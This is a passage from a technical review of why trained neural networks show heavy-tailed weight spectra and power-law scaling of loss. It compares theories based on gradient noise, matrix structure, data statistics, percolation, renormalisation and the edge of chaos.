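Heavy-tailed weights do not require heavy-tailed gradient noise, and researchers disagree about whether gradient noise is heavy-tailed. Simsekli, Sagun and Gurbuzbalaban reported in 2019 that it was, but *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) reports that it was not. That study used four methods because no single estimator of tails is reliable. The noise seemed to fall off faster than any power law, with tails between those of a log-normal and a Gaussian. The study adds that this does not contradict the theory of heavy-tailed weights.

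*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) also reported heavy-tailed gradient noise, in nanoGPT, a small language model trained on web text. It estimated the tail by the same method as the 2019 study. The size of the noise grew in proportion to the size of the gradient.

The disagreement might come from differences in data and networks, or from the choice of which values to pool. In the regression example, the noise at a fixed weight is light-tailed, with a size that depends on $w$. If $w$ varies over time with a power-law distribution, noise pooled over many steps has a power law too. Pooling noise across many weights creates a similar mixture. The proportionality found in nanoGPT fits multiplicative noise, and it means that pooling over steps would mix noise of different sizes. One could settle the question by freezing the network, drawing thousands of batches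 and analysing each weight separately.

### Heavy-tailed eigenvalues without heavy-tailed weights

The Kesten mechanism has a more serious problem when applied to weight matrices. It acts on the weights, so it should make individual weights heavy-tailed. Hodgkinson and colleagues stress that trained networks have heavy-tailed eigenvalues but not heavy-tailed individual weights.

The eigenvalues of a weight matrix can be heavy-tailed even when its entries are not, because eigenvalues also depend on how the entries are arranged. In a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix whose entries are all +1 or −1, the largest eigenvalue of $W^TW/N$ is about 4 if the signs are random and 1,000 if they are all the same, although the entries have the same magnitude in both cases. Martin and Mahoney found that shuffling the entries of a trained matrix restored the Marchenko–Pastur law, so the departure from that law came from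 how the entries were arranged.

Heavy-tailed entries would also give heavy-tailed eigenvalues. If independent entries exceed $t$ in size with probability proportional to $t^{-\mu}$ and $\mu$ is below 4, the largest entries determine the largest eigenvalues. An entry of size $t$ produces an eigenvalue proportional to $t^2$, so the eigenvalue density has exponent $1 + \mu/2$. Martin and Mahoney used such matrices to model trained ones, though they knew that the entries of trained matrices were different.

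| Mechanism | Individual entries | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Independent heavy-tailed entries | Heavy-tailed | Heavy-tailed |
| Kesten mechanism | Heavy-tailed | Heavy-tailed |
| Correlations inherited from the data | Either | Heavy-tailed |
| Structured matrices | Not heavy-tailed | Heavy-tailed |
| Trained weight matrices, as measured | Not heavy-tailed | Heavy-tailed |

A version of the Kesten mechanism that acts directly on eigenvalues might avoid the mismatch, but Hodgkinson and colleagues list this as an open problem. They add that the known version seems to occur mainly when training is chaotic.

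### The structured-matrix model

Their own explanation starts with feature matrices. One example is the matrix of similarities between the last hidden layer's responses to different training examples. They treat training as a compromise between lowering the loss and staying close to the random starting distribution, with a "temperature" that sets the balance. A trained feature matrix $F$ then has a probability density of the form

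$$q(F) \propto (\det F)^{-a}\, e^{-b\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma F^{-1})}\,\pi(F),$$

where $\pi$ is the density before training, $\Sigma$ describes the correlations between the labels, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The determinant factor favours small eigenvalues, while the exponential factor keeps them away from zero.

The tail depends on how strongly the eigenvalues repel one another. For a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with diagonal entries $p$ and $r$ and off-diagonal entry $c$, the gap between the eigenvalues is $\sqrt{(p - r)^2 + 4c^2}$. The gap closes only if both $p = r$ and $c = 0$, so very small gaps are rare. If the structure of the matrix forces $c$ to be zero, the gap closes whenever $p = r$, and the repulsion disappears. Restricting the possible eigenvectors thus weakens repulsion.

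Hodgkinson and colleagues measure the total repulsion by a parameter $\kappa$, which I will call $R$. For a network with 10 outputs and 1,000 training examples, one important feature matrix has 10,000 rows. $R$ is 10,000 if the matrix has no special structure and zero if it is diagonal. It is about 100 if every eigenvector combines one pattern across the outputs with one pattern across the examples. Other researchers have suggested that real networks roughly have this structure.

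If $R$ grows without limit as the matrix gets larger, the spectrum generally has a sharp edge. If $R$ stays finite, the feature matrix has a power-law tail with exponent

$$1 + \frac{R}{2}(Q - 1),$$

where $Q > 1$ has a role like that of the aspect ratio. With $Q = 2$, the exponent is 3 for $R = 4$ and 2 for $R = 2$. Stronger structure gives a heavier tail, continuously and without a critical value of $R$. The entries of the matrix do not have to be heavy-tailed. In the full model, heavy tails have three independent sources: correlations in the data, low temperature in training, and restricted eigenvectors.

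The same model can also produce power-law gradients. If the neural tangent kernel follows a closely related distribution, and the network's remaining errors are Gaussian and independent of the kernel, the sizes of the gradients follow power laws both near zero and at large values.

For weight matrices the prediction is weaker. The density of large eigenvalues is proportional to

$$\lambda^{R(Q+1)/2 - 1}\,e^{-\beta\lambda},$$

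where $\beta$ sets the cut-off. This eventually falls exponentially, so it is not heavy-tailed in the strict sense. When $R$ is close to zero, it resembles a power law with exponent one up to the cut-off, whereas the exponents that Martin and Mahoney fitted were mostly between 2 and 4. Fitting a pure power law near a cut-off inflates the exponent, which may account for part of the difference.

Hodgkinson and colleagues show that these curves fit the spectra of small networks trained with different batch sizes, with $R$ falling from infinity to 0.001 across the stages. The fits support the overall shape of the curves, but the researchers fitted $R$ to each spectrum rather than calculating it from the architecture or training. The model therefore explains how heavy-tailed eigenvalues can arise from ordinary entries, but not yet why a particular network has the tail it does.

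### Why the data cannot be the whole explanation

A simpler explanation is that networks inherit their spectra from the power-law covariances of their data. Hodgkinson and colleagues accept that the data contributes but argue that it is not the only cause. If the data's tail were heavier than any the network adds, the features would have the same exponent as the data. Different architectures trained on the same data should then have similar exponents, but they do not.

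Martin and Mahoney's measurements illustrate the point. The final layers of several networks trained on ImageNet had these exponents:

| Network | Exponent of the final layer |
|---|---|
| VGG16 | 2.09 |
| VGG16 with batch normalisation | 3.03 |
| AlexNet | 3.02 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.54 |
| Inception v3 | 4.48 |

The comparison between the two versions of VGG16 is the most informative, since they differ in design mainly in batch normalisation. Some of the spread may be fitting error, because the method is reliable only for exponents between about 1.5 and 3.5.

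### Heavy tails without gradient noise

Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024, 2025) found that heavy-tailed spectra can emerge even when every step uses all the data, so random batches are not necessary to produce them. According to Liu's summary of their result in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026), large full-batch steps of gradient descent or Adam first push one eigenvalue out of the Marchenko–Pastur bulk, and later steps stretch the bulk into a heavy tail.

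Liu studied how long this takes. The networks had $d$ inputs and $1.5d$ hidden units, with $d$ between 200 and 1,000, and learned a target that depended on a single direction in the input. The main runs trained only the first layer. On its first step, Adam moves nearly every weight by the same amount, the learning rate $\eta$. The signs of these moves form one coherent pattern, as in the matrix of identical signs, so the moves add up. With 1,500 hidden units and $\eta = 0.1$, the pattern contributes an eigenvalue of roughly $0.1^2 \times 1{,}500 = 15$, while the random bulk ends near 5.

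Among the runs that developed a heavy tail, the number of steps required was roughly proportional to

$$g^{-0.63}\, d^{\,0.77},$$

where $g$ is the distance of the outlier from the bulk after the first step. Doubling the width lengthened the wait by about 70%, and doubling the gap shortened it by about a third. The formula explained 68% of the variance. Its exponents also depend on Liu's definition of a heavy tail, which combines several thresholds.

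An outlier alone does not produce a heavy tail. Liu proved that if the gradient keeps the same single pattern, Adam's updates also keep a single pattern and never form a tail. For a tail to form, something has to spread the change over many directions. Liu measured this spreading but did not derive it. In Liu's runs, plain gradient descent never produced a heavy tail, even when large steps created an outlier. This differs from the earlier finding for gradient descent, and the learning rates and the definition of a tail may both contribute to the difference.

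These experiments show that heavy tails can form without gradient noise. Noise may still make the tails heavier, as the batch-size experiments suggest.

### Why spectra predict the quality of a model

The link between weight spectra and test accuracy was one reason to suspect a cause as general as criticality. In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) offer a statistical explanation instead. The last layer of a network turns features into labels. If the features only faintly represent a distinction between labels, the weights must be large in the corresponding direction to compensate. The final weights thus contain information about how well the features suit the task.

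To make this precise, Wilson and colleagues calculate the Bayes free energy, which is low when the features make the observed labels probable. Under idealised assumptions, including a perfect fit to the training data, they can compute it from the last layer's weights alone, apart from terms that are the same for all models trained on the same data. With the best choice of a scale parameter, it equals a constant plus

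$$\frac12 \ln \frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues}}{\text{geometric mean of the eigenvalues}}.$$

Eigenvalues of 1 and 1 give zero, while 1.9 and 0.1 give 0.42. The best possible spectrum therefore has equal eigenvalues, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that heavier tails are better.

For image networks trained on ImageNet, the free energy had a rank correlation of −0.71 with test accuracy. The correlation was −0.66 for six Pythia language models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. With only six models in each family, chance would produce correlations at least that strong about 18% of the time for Pythia and 10% for Qwen3.5, so the evidence from language models is weak.

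Wilson and colleagues also used the structured-matrix model to describe networks' spectra during training. They report an optimal "heaviness", $R/\beta$, which an image network reached when its test error was lowest. However, this agreement follows from their method. For a given $R$ and matrix shape, their heaviness measures the average size of the eigenvalues and is optimal when that average equals one over the scale parameter. They set the scale parameter to one over the average at the epoch with the lowest test error. When they recalculated the scale parameter at every epoch from the current weights, the free energy correlated poorly with test error.

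In the Pythia models, $R/\beta$ reached its optimum early, and $R$ then rose as the models improved. Wilson and colleagues associate a larger $R$ with a heavier tail because they hold $\beta$ fixed. When the average eigenvalue is fixed instead, as it is at their optimum, a larger $R$ means stronger repulsion and a lighter tail. Liu likewise found that the networks with the heaviest tails did not consistently generalise best.

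The free energy failed to predict accuracy in vision transformers and in networks that apply dropout just before the last layer. The older measures based on tail exponents did no better in vision transformers.

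## Power-law improvement of loss with scale

The power law with the greatest practical importance relates a network's loss to its scale. Let $N$ now stand for the number of weights in a language model, and $D$ for the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text. The loss on new text is roughly

$$\mathcal{L}(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_N}} + \frac{B}{D^{\alpha_D}}.$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains because no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few weights and too little data.

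Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported power laws of this kind for language models in 2020. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula above to the Chinchilla family of models. They found exponents of 0.34 for weights and 0.28 for data, and a later reanalysis found 0.35 and 0.37, according to *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024).

Training takes about $C = 6ND$ arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must be trained on less data. With the best split between size and data, the loss above $E$ falls as a power of $C$ with exponent $\alpha_N\alpha_D/(\alpha_N + \alpha_D)$, or about 0.18, so ten times the computation removes about a third of it.

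Kaplan and colleagues found that the best split has the number of weights growing as $C^{0.73}$, while Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent close to 0.5. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced most of this difference with transformers that had only two layers and read 100 tokens at a time. Their exponent was 0.74 when they counted weights without those that turn tokens into vectors, and close to 0.5 when they included them.

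### How well the power law fits

A plot of loss against size on log-log axes should bend because of $E$. If $E = 1.8$ and $\alpha_N = 0.35$, making a model with a loss of 2.3 ten times larger lowers the loss to 2.02, so a straight line through the two points has a slope of only −0.056. Over the next tenfold increase in size, the slope is −0.027. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving $E$ out of the fit almost halved the exponent for six Pythia models.

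Nobody can measure $E$ separately, so every fit has to estimate it along with the exponent, which makes the exponents imprecise. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla results one model size at a time, the data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 and also depended on which points they included. A small neural network predicted held-out Chinchilla losses with about half the squared error of the formula.

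They also compared the power law with an exponential approach to $E$. The power law's squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller for loss against data and, with one exception, 5 to 100 times smaller for loss against size. This rules out an exponential, but a slowly bending curve would be harder to exclude. The evidence for a power law is good, but the exponents are not precise enough to match to a universality class.

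### A power law inherited from the data

The main rival to criticality needs only one sum. Suppose that the covariance matrix of the data has eigenvalues $i^{-(1+a)}$, ranked from the largest down. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along one direction. A model that captures the first $N$ directions perfectly and misses the rest has a squared error of

$$\sum_{i > N} i^{-(1+a)} \approx \int_N^\infty x^{-(1+a)}\,dx = \frac{N^{-a}}{a}.$$

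With $a = 0.5$, increasing $N$ tenfold multiplies the error by $10^{-0.5}$, or 0.32. The first 100 directions leave 7.7% of the total variance unexplained, and the first 1,000 leave 2.4%.

This derivation works for any positive $a$, so it needs no tuning, and the exponent varies continuously with the data. The network it describes has no phases. If the eigenvalues fell exponentially, the loss would too, so this account can be tested by changing the data's spectrum and checking whether the exponent changes as predicted. The derivation assumes that the number of captured directions grows in proportion to the number of weights.

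Maloney, Roberts and Sully solved a fuller version in 2022. They generate data from hidden features with a power-law spectrum and train only the model's last layer, on top of fixed random features. This scaling law therefore requires neither feature learning nor the heavy-tailed weight spectra that training can produce.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, started from geometry instead. Assume that the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension $d$ and that the network divides it into $N$ cells, each of width about $N^{-1/d}$. A linear function within a cell misses a smooth target by an amount proportional to the square of the width. The squared error is then proportional to the fourth power of the width, so

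$$\mathcal{L} - E \propto N^{-4/d}.$$

An exponent of 0.35 would correspond to about 11 dimensions, and an exponent of 0.1 to 40. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relation by training networks to imitate random "teacher" networks, which let them vary the dimension and measure it separately from the exponent. They also tested the relation on image classifiers and GPT-type language models.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) showed that the geometric and spectral accounts are equivalent for very wide networks, where the relevant spectrum is that of a kernel. The paper also distinguished this kind of scaling from a simpler kind, in which the loss approaches a well-behaved limit as the data or the width becomes infinite. In experiments on an image task, changing the images or adding noise to them strongly changed the exponents, while merging the classes into broader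 ones did not, as one would expect if the exponents come from the inputs.

### Skills and the statistics of language

Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network learns many separate skills, which they call quanta, in order of how often each is useful. If the $k$-th skill is useful with frequency $k^{-(1+a)}$ and a network has room for $N$ skills, the loss from the missing ones is the same sum as before, $N^{-a}/a$. Skills should therefore appear one after another, even though the total loss falls smoothly.

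The picture also links the exponents for weights and data. In $D$ examples, the $k$-th skill comes up about $D\,k^{-(1+a)}$ times. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, it learns roughly the first $D^{1/(1+a)}$ skills, and the loss falls as $D^{-a/(1+a)}$. An exponent of 0.35 for weights would imply 0.26 for data. That is close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues reported but well below the reanalysed value of 0.37 ± 0.02. The mismatch could mean that the number of skills does not grow in proportion to the number of weights.

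Those accounts fit the exponent or infer it from an assumed distribution. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculated it from two properties of the text. One is how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the model reads more context. With $n$ tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty $H_n$ approaches its limit as $n^{-g}$. The other is how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance $n$ between them. The researchers describe this decay as $n^{-c}$.

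The derivation has three steps:

1. Estimating a correlation from $D$ tokens leaves a random error proportional to $D^{-1/2}$. A correlation at distance $n$ is detectable only if $n^{-c}$ exceeds that error.
2. The longest usable context is therefore proportional to $D^{1/(2c)}$.
3. If the network quickly learns to make good use of any context within that range, the loss is limited by the range itself. The excess loss then falls as $D^{-g/(2c)}$.

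For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that language models wrote, Cagnetta and colleagues measured $g = 0.325$ and $c = 0.88$, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. Ten times the data should therefore lengthen the usable context 3.7-fold and remove 35% of the excess loss. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. The measured loss curves of small transformers agreed with both values over most of the range tested. When they rescaled the losses for different context lengths by the predicted powers of $n$, the curves also fell close to a single curve, which is a stricter test than matching one slope.

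The theory has no free parameters, but $g$ came from the losses of trained networks because counting long contexts directly is infeasible. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that $g$ describes the text. Correlations in WikiText follow one power law at short distances and another at long distances, and the prediction uses only the short-distance one. Even with the largest training sets, the usable context was only a few tens of tokens, so the theory remains untested at the scale of current commercial models.

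### Fixed exponents

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, take the opposite view, that the exponents in language models do not depend on the details of the data. They combine three mechanisms:

- Training time. A language model converts scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. As the predictions become more certain, the gradients shrink as a power law, and the loss falls as training time to the power −1/3.
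- Width. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere. The resulting loss is proportional to one over the width $m$.
- Depth. Many layers do similar work, and averaging their errors gives a loss proportional to one over the number of layers $\ell$.

A transformer of width $m$ and depth $\ell$ has about $N = 12m^2\ell$ weights. At the best ratio of width to depth, both $m$ and $\ell$ grow as $N^{1/3}$, so the loss falls as $N^{-1/3}$. If training time is proportional to the amount of data $D$, the data exponent is also one third, and the exponent for computation is one sixth.

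These values are close to the reanalysed Chinchilla exponents. When Liu and Gore left the time exponent free in four Pythia models, they obtained values between 0.31 and 0.37. Their Pythia evidence for width and depth is weaker, because they fitted three coefficients to six models with the exponents fixed in advance. Theories with slightly different exponents are also hard to tell apart. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) derives an exponent of one seventh for computation instead of one sixth. A tenfold increase in computation would leave 72% of the excess loss with an exponent of one seventh and 68% with one sixth.

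Liu and Gore suggest that their theory and that of Cagnetta and colleagues could describe different stages of training. The data would set the exponent early on, when predictions are still uncertain, and softmax would set it later. Following training on one data set through both stages would test this.

| Account | Prediction that distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| Spectrum of the data | Changing the spectrum changes the exponent |
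| Sharma and Kaplan | The exponent for weights is four divided by the dimension of the data |
| Michaud and colleagues | Separate skills appear in order of frequency |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | The data exponent is $g/(2c)$, and losses at different context lengths collapse |
| Liu and Gore | The exponents stay at one third when the data change |

Liu and Gore describe current language models as a universality class, and Cagnetta and colleagues use the term for architectures that have the same exponents on a given data set. Neither theory places the network at a critical point.

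### Percolation in the data

Brill's theory includes a critical point, which is a property of the data. The theory treats every possible input as a site on a high-dimensional grid. Two neighbouring sites have a bond if the same rule gives the right answer for both, and $p$ is the fraction of neighbouring pairs with a bond. Sites joined by bonds form clusters, and a network can learn each cluster as a single task.

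Percolation theory describes such clusters, which are all finite when $p$ is below a critical value $p_c$. Above $p_c$, one giant cluster spans the grid. At $p_c$, the number of clusters of size $s$ falls as $s^{-5/2}$ if the grid has at least six dimensions. The control parameter is $p$, and the clusters with no characteristic size are groups of inputs, not bursts of activity in a network.

Brill treats the clusters as the skills described by Michaud and colleagues, and derives an exponent of 1 for model size and 0.5 for data. Model size here means the number of independent adjustable quantities, which may not be proportional to the number of weights. If this number is instead proportional to the network's width, Brill estimates an exponent of about 0.39 for the number of weights, close to the Chinchilla value.

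However, one step of this derivation looks wrong. Brill ranks the clusters by the chance that a random *input* belongs to a cluster larger than $s$, which falls as $s^{-1/2}$ and makes the $k$-th largest cluster proportional to $k^{-2}$. But a cluster's rank is the number of *clusters* at least as large, which falls as $s^{-3/2}$, so the $k$-th largest should be proportional to $k^{-2/3}$. These sizes fall too slowly for the sum over the remaining clusters to converge, so the predicted power law disappears.

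Brill's simulations would not reveal the problem, because they grew each cluster outwards from a starting site. A cluster grown this way is a critical branching process, whose sizes have exponent 3/2 instead of 5/2, so the simulated data had the distribution that the theory assumes. The simulations also used a form of nearest-neighbour regression as the learner, so they do not show how a neural network would behave.

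Even if the derivation can be repaired, a power law in the loss would not require data at the critical point. Above $p_c$, one cluster dominates and the theory reduces to that of Sharma and Kaplan, which has its own power law. Brill also states that nothing in the model drives the data to $p_c$, unlike in self-organised criticality. The suggested explanation is that people would tend to collect data sets near $p_c$, because data far below it are too random to learn from and data far above it depend on too many dimensions at once. Nobody has yet measured $p$ in natural data.

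### The modes a network has not learned

The renormalisation group is physicists' standard method for studying critical points. It removes the finest details of a system, rescales what is left, and tracks how the system's parameters change. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) applied it to very wide networks trained with added noise on data with a power-law spectrum.

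They split the network's output into modes, the eigenfunctions of its kernel. Let mode $k$ have eigenvalue $k^{-(1+a)}$, and let the target's squared size in that mode be $k^{-(1+b)}$. After training on $D$ examples, the network has learned a fraction

$$\frac{k^{-(1+a)}}{k^{-(1+a)} + \kappa/D}$$

of the target in mode $k$, where $\kappa$ is the noise level. The fraction is one half at

$$k_D = (D/\kappa)^{1/(1+a)}.$$

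With $a = 0.2$, the network has learned 94% of a mode ten times below this threshold and 6% of one ten times above it.

The modes above $k_D$ are the critical part of the system. In the equations, $D/\kappa$ acts like a mass, which suppresses fluctuations in the modes the network can learn. Above $k_D$, this term is negligible and the fluctuations have no characteristic scale. More data raises $k_D$, so there is a critical region as long as some modes remain unlearned. At the edge of chaos, by contrast, the critical quantity is the growth of a signal from layer to layer.

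The loss from the unlearned part of the target is about $k_D^{-b}$, so it falls as $D^{-b/(1+a)}$. Random variation between trained networks adds a term that falls as $D^{-a/(1+a)}$. In the main example, with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$, these exponents are 0.25 and 0.17. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, both exponents are one third, the same value that Liu and Gore attribute to softmax, so an exponent of one third is not enough to identify the mechanism.

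Peraza Coppola and colleagues use the renormalisation group to explain why the exponents are robust, but they assume a power-law spectrum, so their analysis does not explain where the power law comes from. They added a nonlinear term, of the kind that a finite width or a different loss function can produce, and found that it changes the loss curve for small data sets. Its effect fades as $D$ grows, and the exponents approach those of the simpler theory. The calculation covers only weak nonlinearity, so it may not apply to networks whose features change a lot during training.

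### What the exponents reveal

Many of these results suggest that the exponent depends more on the data than on the network. On this view, any sufficiently flexible network learns the strong patterns first and the weak ones later, so the shape of the loss curve follows the spectrum of the data. A power law would then not be evidence of useful internal representations, since random features can also produce one. It also would not show when a model acquires a particular ability.

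Comparisons between fields support this view. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to models of gene activity in single cells. The exponents were 0.81 for weights and 0.57 for data, far from the values for language, although the fit used only 22 combinations of size and data. Liu and Gore limit their claim to current language models, but this result shows that exponents near one third are not a general property of transformers.

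*LLMs on the Line* (2025) also found that pretraining data matter much more than architecture. But it measured how the loss on one data set changes with the loss on another, and that relationship can be the same for two architectures even when their losses fall at different rates with size.

The best reply comes from Barkeshli and colleagues, who found power-law loss curves in networks trained on data without any power laws. They built a graph of about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 randomly placed links and generated sequences by stepping from node to node at random. The correlations in such a sequence fade exponentially. They then made the data gradually more like language while keeping a two-layer transformer and the same training method:

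| Training data | Exponent for weights | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks on the graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Sequences with the word-pair frequencies of web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The first row shows that loss can fall as a power law even when the data contain no power laws. This is less surprising for the amount of data than for the number of weights, because a program that counted how often each step occurs would estimate every probability with a squared error proportional to $1/D$, and its excess loss would therefore fall as $1/D$ whatever the data. The network's exponent of 0.75 is lower than the counting program's exponent of 1 and depends on the graph, since a graph of 1,000 nodes gave 0.68. Counting does not explain the dependence on the number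 of weights. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that larger networks may be easier to optimise, and that perfect optimisation at every size might remove that power law.

The remaining rows support the data view, because the exponents changed when only the data did. However, changing the network or its training can also change the exponents. On the same web text, two-layer transformers had an exponent of 0.35 for weights with the standard parameterisation and 0.50 with the one in the table. The parameterisation in the table keeps features changing at a useful rate in wide networks, but it may not be the whole cause of the difference, because the context length and batch size differed too. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found steeper loss curves with optimisers that rescale their steps in different directions. Their experiments used random features,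 and it is still unknown whether the effect carries over to large language models.

According to *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026), six classifiers trained to distinguish the same two kinds of particle jet had data exponents from 0.037 to 0.105. The data were the same, so the difference must come from the classifiers, their training or the fits. The exponent seems to depend on how a particular network learns particular data, as it does in the solvable model of Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*. The network may therefore affect the exponent, but this is not evidence that the network has to be critical.

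### Moving a network off the edge of chaos

If the edge of chaos caused the scaling law, moving the initial weights away from it should destroy the power law or at least change its exponent. The move could also have a weaker effect, either raising the whole loss curve without changing the exponent or preventing the network from training at all.

Theory suggests that the weaker effects are more likely. In the theory of Peraza Coppola and colleagues, the initial weights affect the loss through the eigenvalues of the kernel. If leaving the edge multiplies all the eigenvalues by the same factor $f$, the loss from the unlearned part of the target is what it would be with $fD$ examples instead of $D$, so its exponent is unchanged. With $a$ and $b$ both equal to 0.5, reducing the eigenvalues to an eighth would double this loss at every $D$. The loss from random variation between networks would fall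 to a quarter, also with no change of exponent. The exponent would change only if the eigenvalues began to fall off at a different rate, and there is no obvious reason for a modest change in weight variance to cause that in a network of moderate depth.

A very deep plain network far from the edge of chaos does not train at all, so it has no useful loss curve to fit. In the experiments of Schoenholz and colleagues, networks could be trained up to a depth of about six depth scales.

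The two-layer transformers reproduced the main scaling laws of much deeper models, which is a further reason to doubt the edge-of-chaos explanation. The edge of chaos matters because small factors multiply over many layers, so it should have little effect in a network with only two.

No published experiment seems to have measured the exponent of the loss curve on both sides of the edge of chaos. Zhang and colleagues found the lowest test loss near the edge but did not compare network sizes. Wang and Du compared sizes and found no significant correlation between their gradient-cascade exponent and how performance depended on size.

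*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment. It trained transformers with 0.1 to 1.5 billion weights from two initialisations. The standard one set the variance of each weight to one over the width, and the smaller one set it to one over the width squared, which is about 2,000 times lower for the largest model. The smaller initialisation gave a lower loss at every model size, although a plain tanh network with weights that small would lose its signal within a few layers.

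The advantage of smaller initial weights shrank from about 0.05 in the smallest model to 0.003 in the largest, which could easily be mistaken for a change of exponent. Hang and colleagues traced the shrinkage to two details of the architecture. Normalisation layers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and this constant was larger than the signal when the initial weights were small. Attention also tended to concentrate on the first token. After they corrected both, the advantage persisted as the models grew, and they estimate that it was equivalent to 79% more weights. If that figure holds at every size, the smaller initial weights changed the prefactor but not the exponent. With an exponent of 0.35, the part of the loss that depends on size would fall by about 18%.

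Hang and colleagues did not fit an exponent, and four sizes would constrain one poorly. They call the smaller setting a "critical initialization", by which they mean that the layers' combined output is about as large as the original input passing through the skip connections. Performance got worse when they reduced the weights further. This setting balances the two signals, but it does not test the edge of chaos, because the networks use skip connections and normalisation.

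A direct test would use plain networks, without either of those features, at one moderate depth and many widths. Under the limit of six depth scales, a 20-layer network should remain trainable until $\chi_1$, the factor by which each layer multiplies a small squared distance, falls below about 0.74. One could train several series of networks, each with its own value of $\chi_1$ between 0.74 and a little above 1, and tune the learning rate separately for every network. The weight variance would need a correction for width because the critical point shifts as networks grow, and Vock and Meisel also recommend accounting for this shift when scaling networks up. Without the correction, each series would drift relative to the edge and could show a false change in exponent. The fit should use the same $E$ for all the series, since they learn the same task. Parallel curves for the loss above $E$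 would mean that the edge of chaos affects only the prefactor, whereas a power law that appeared only near $\chi_1 = 1$ would be the first strong evidence that the edge of chaos causes the scaling law.
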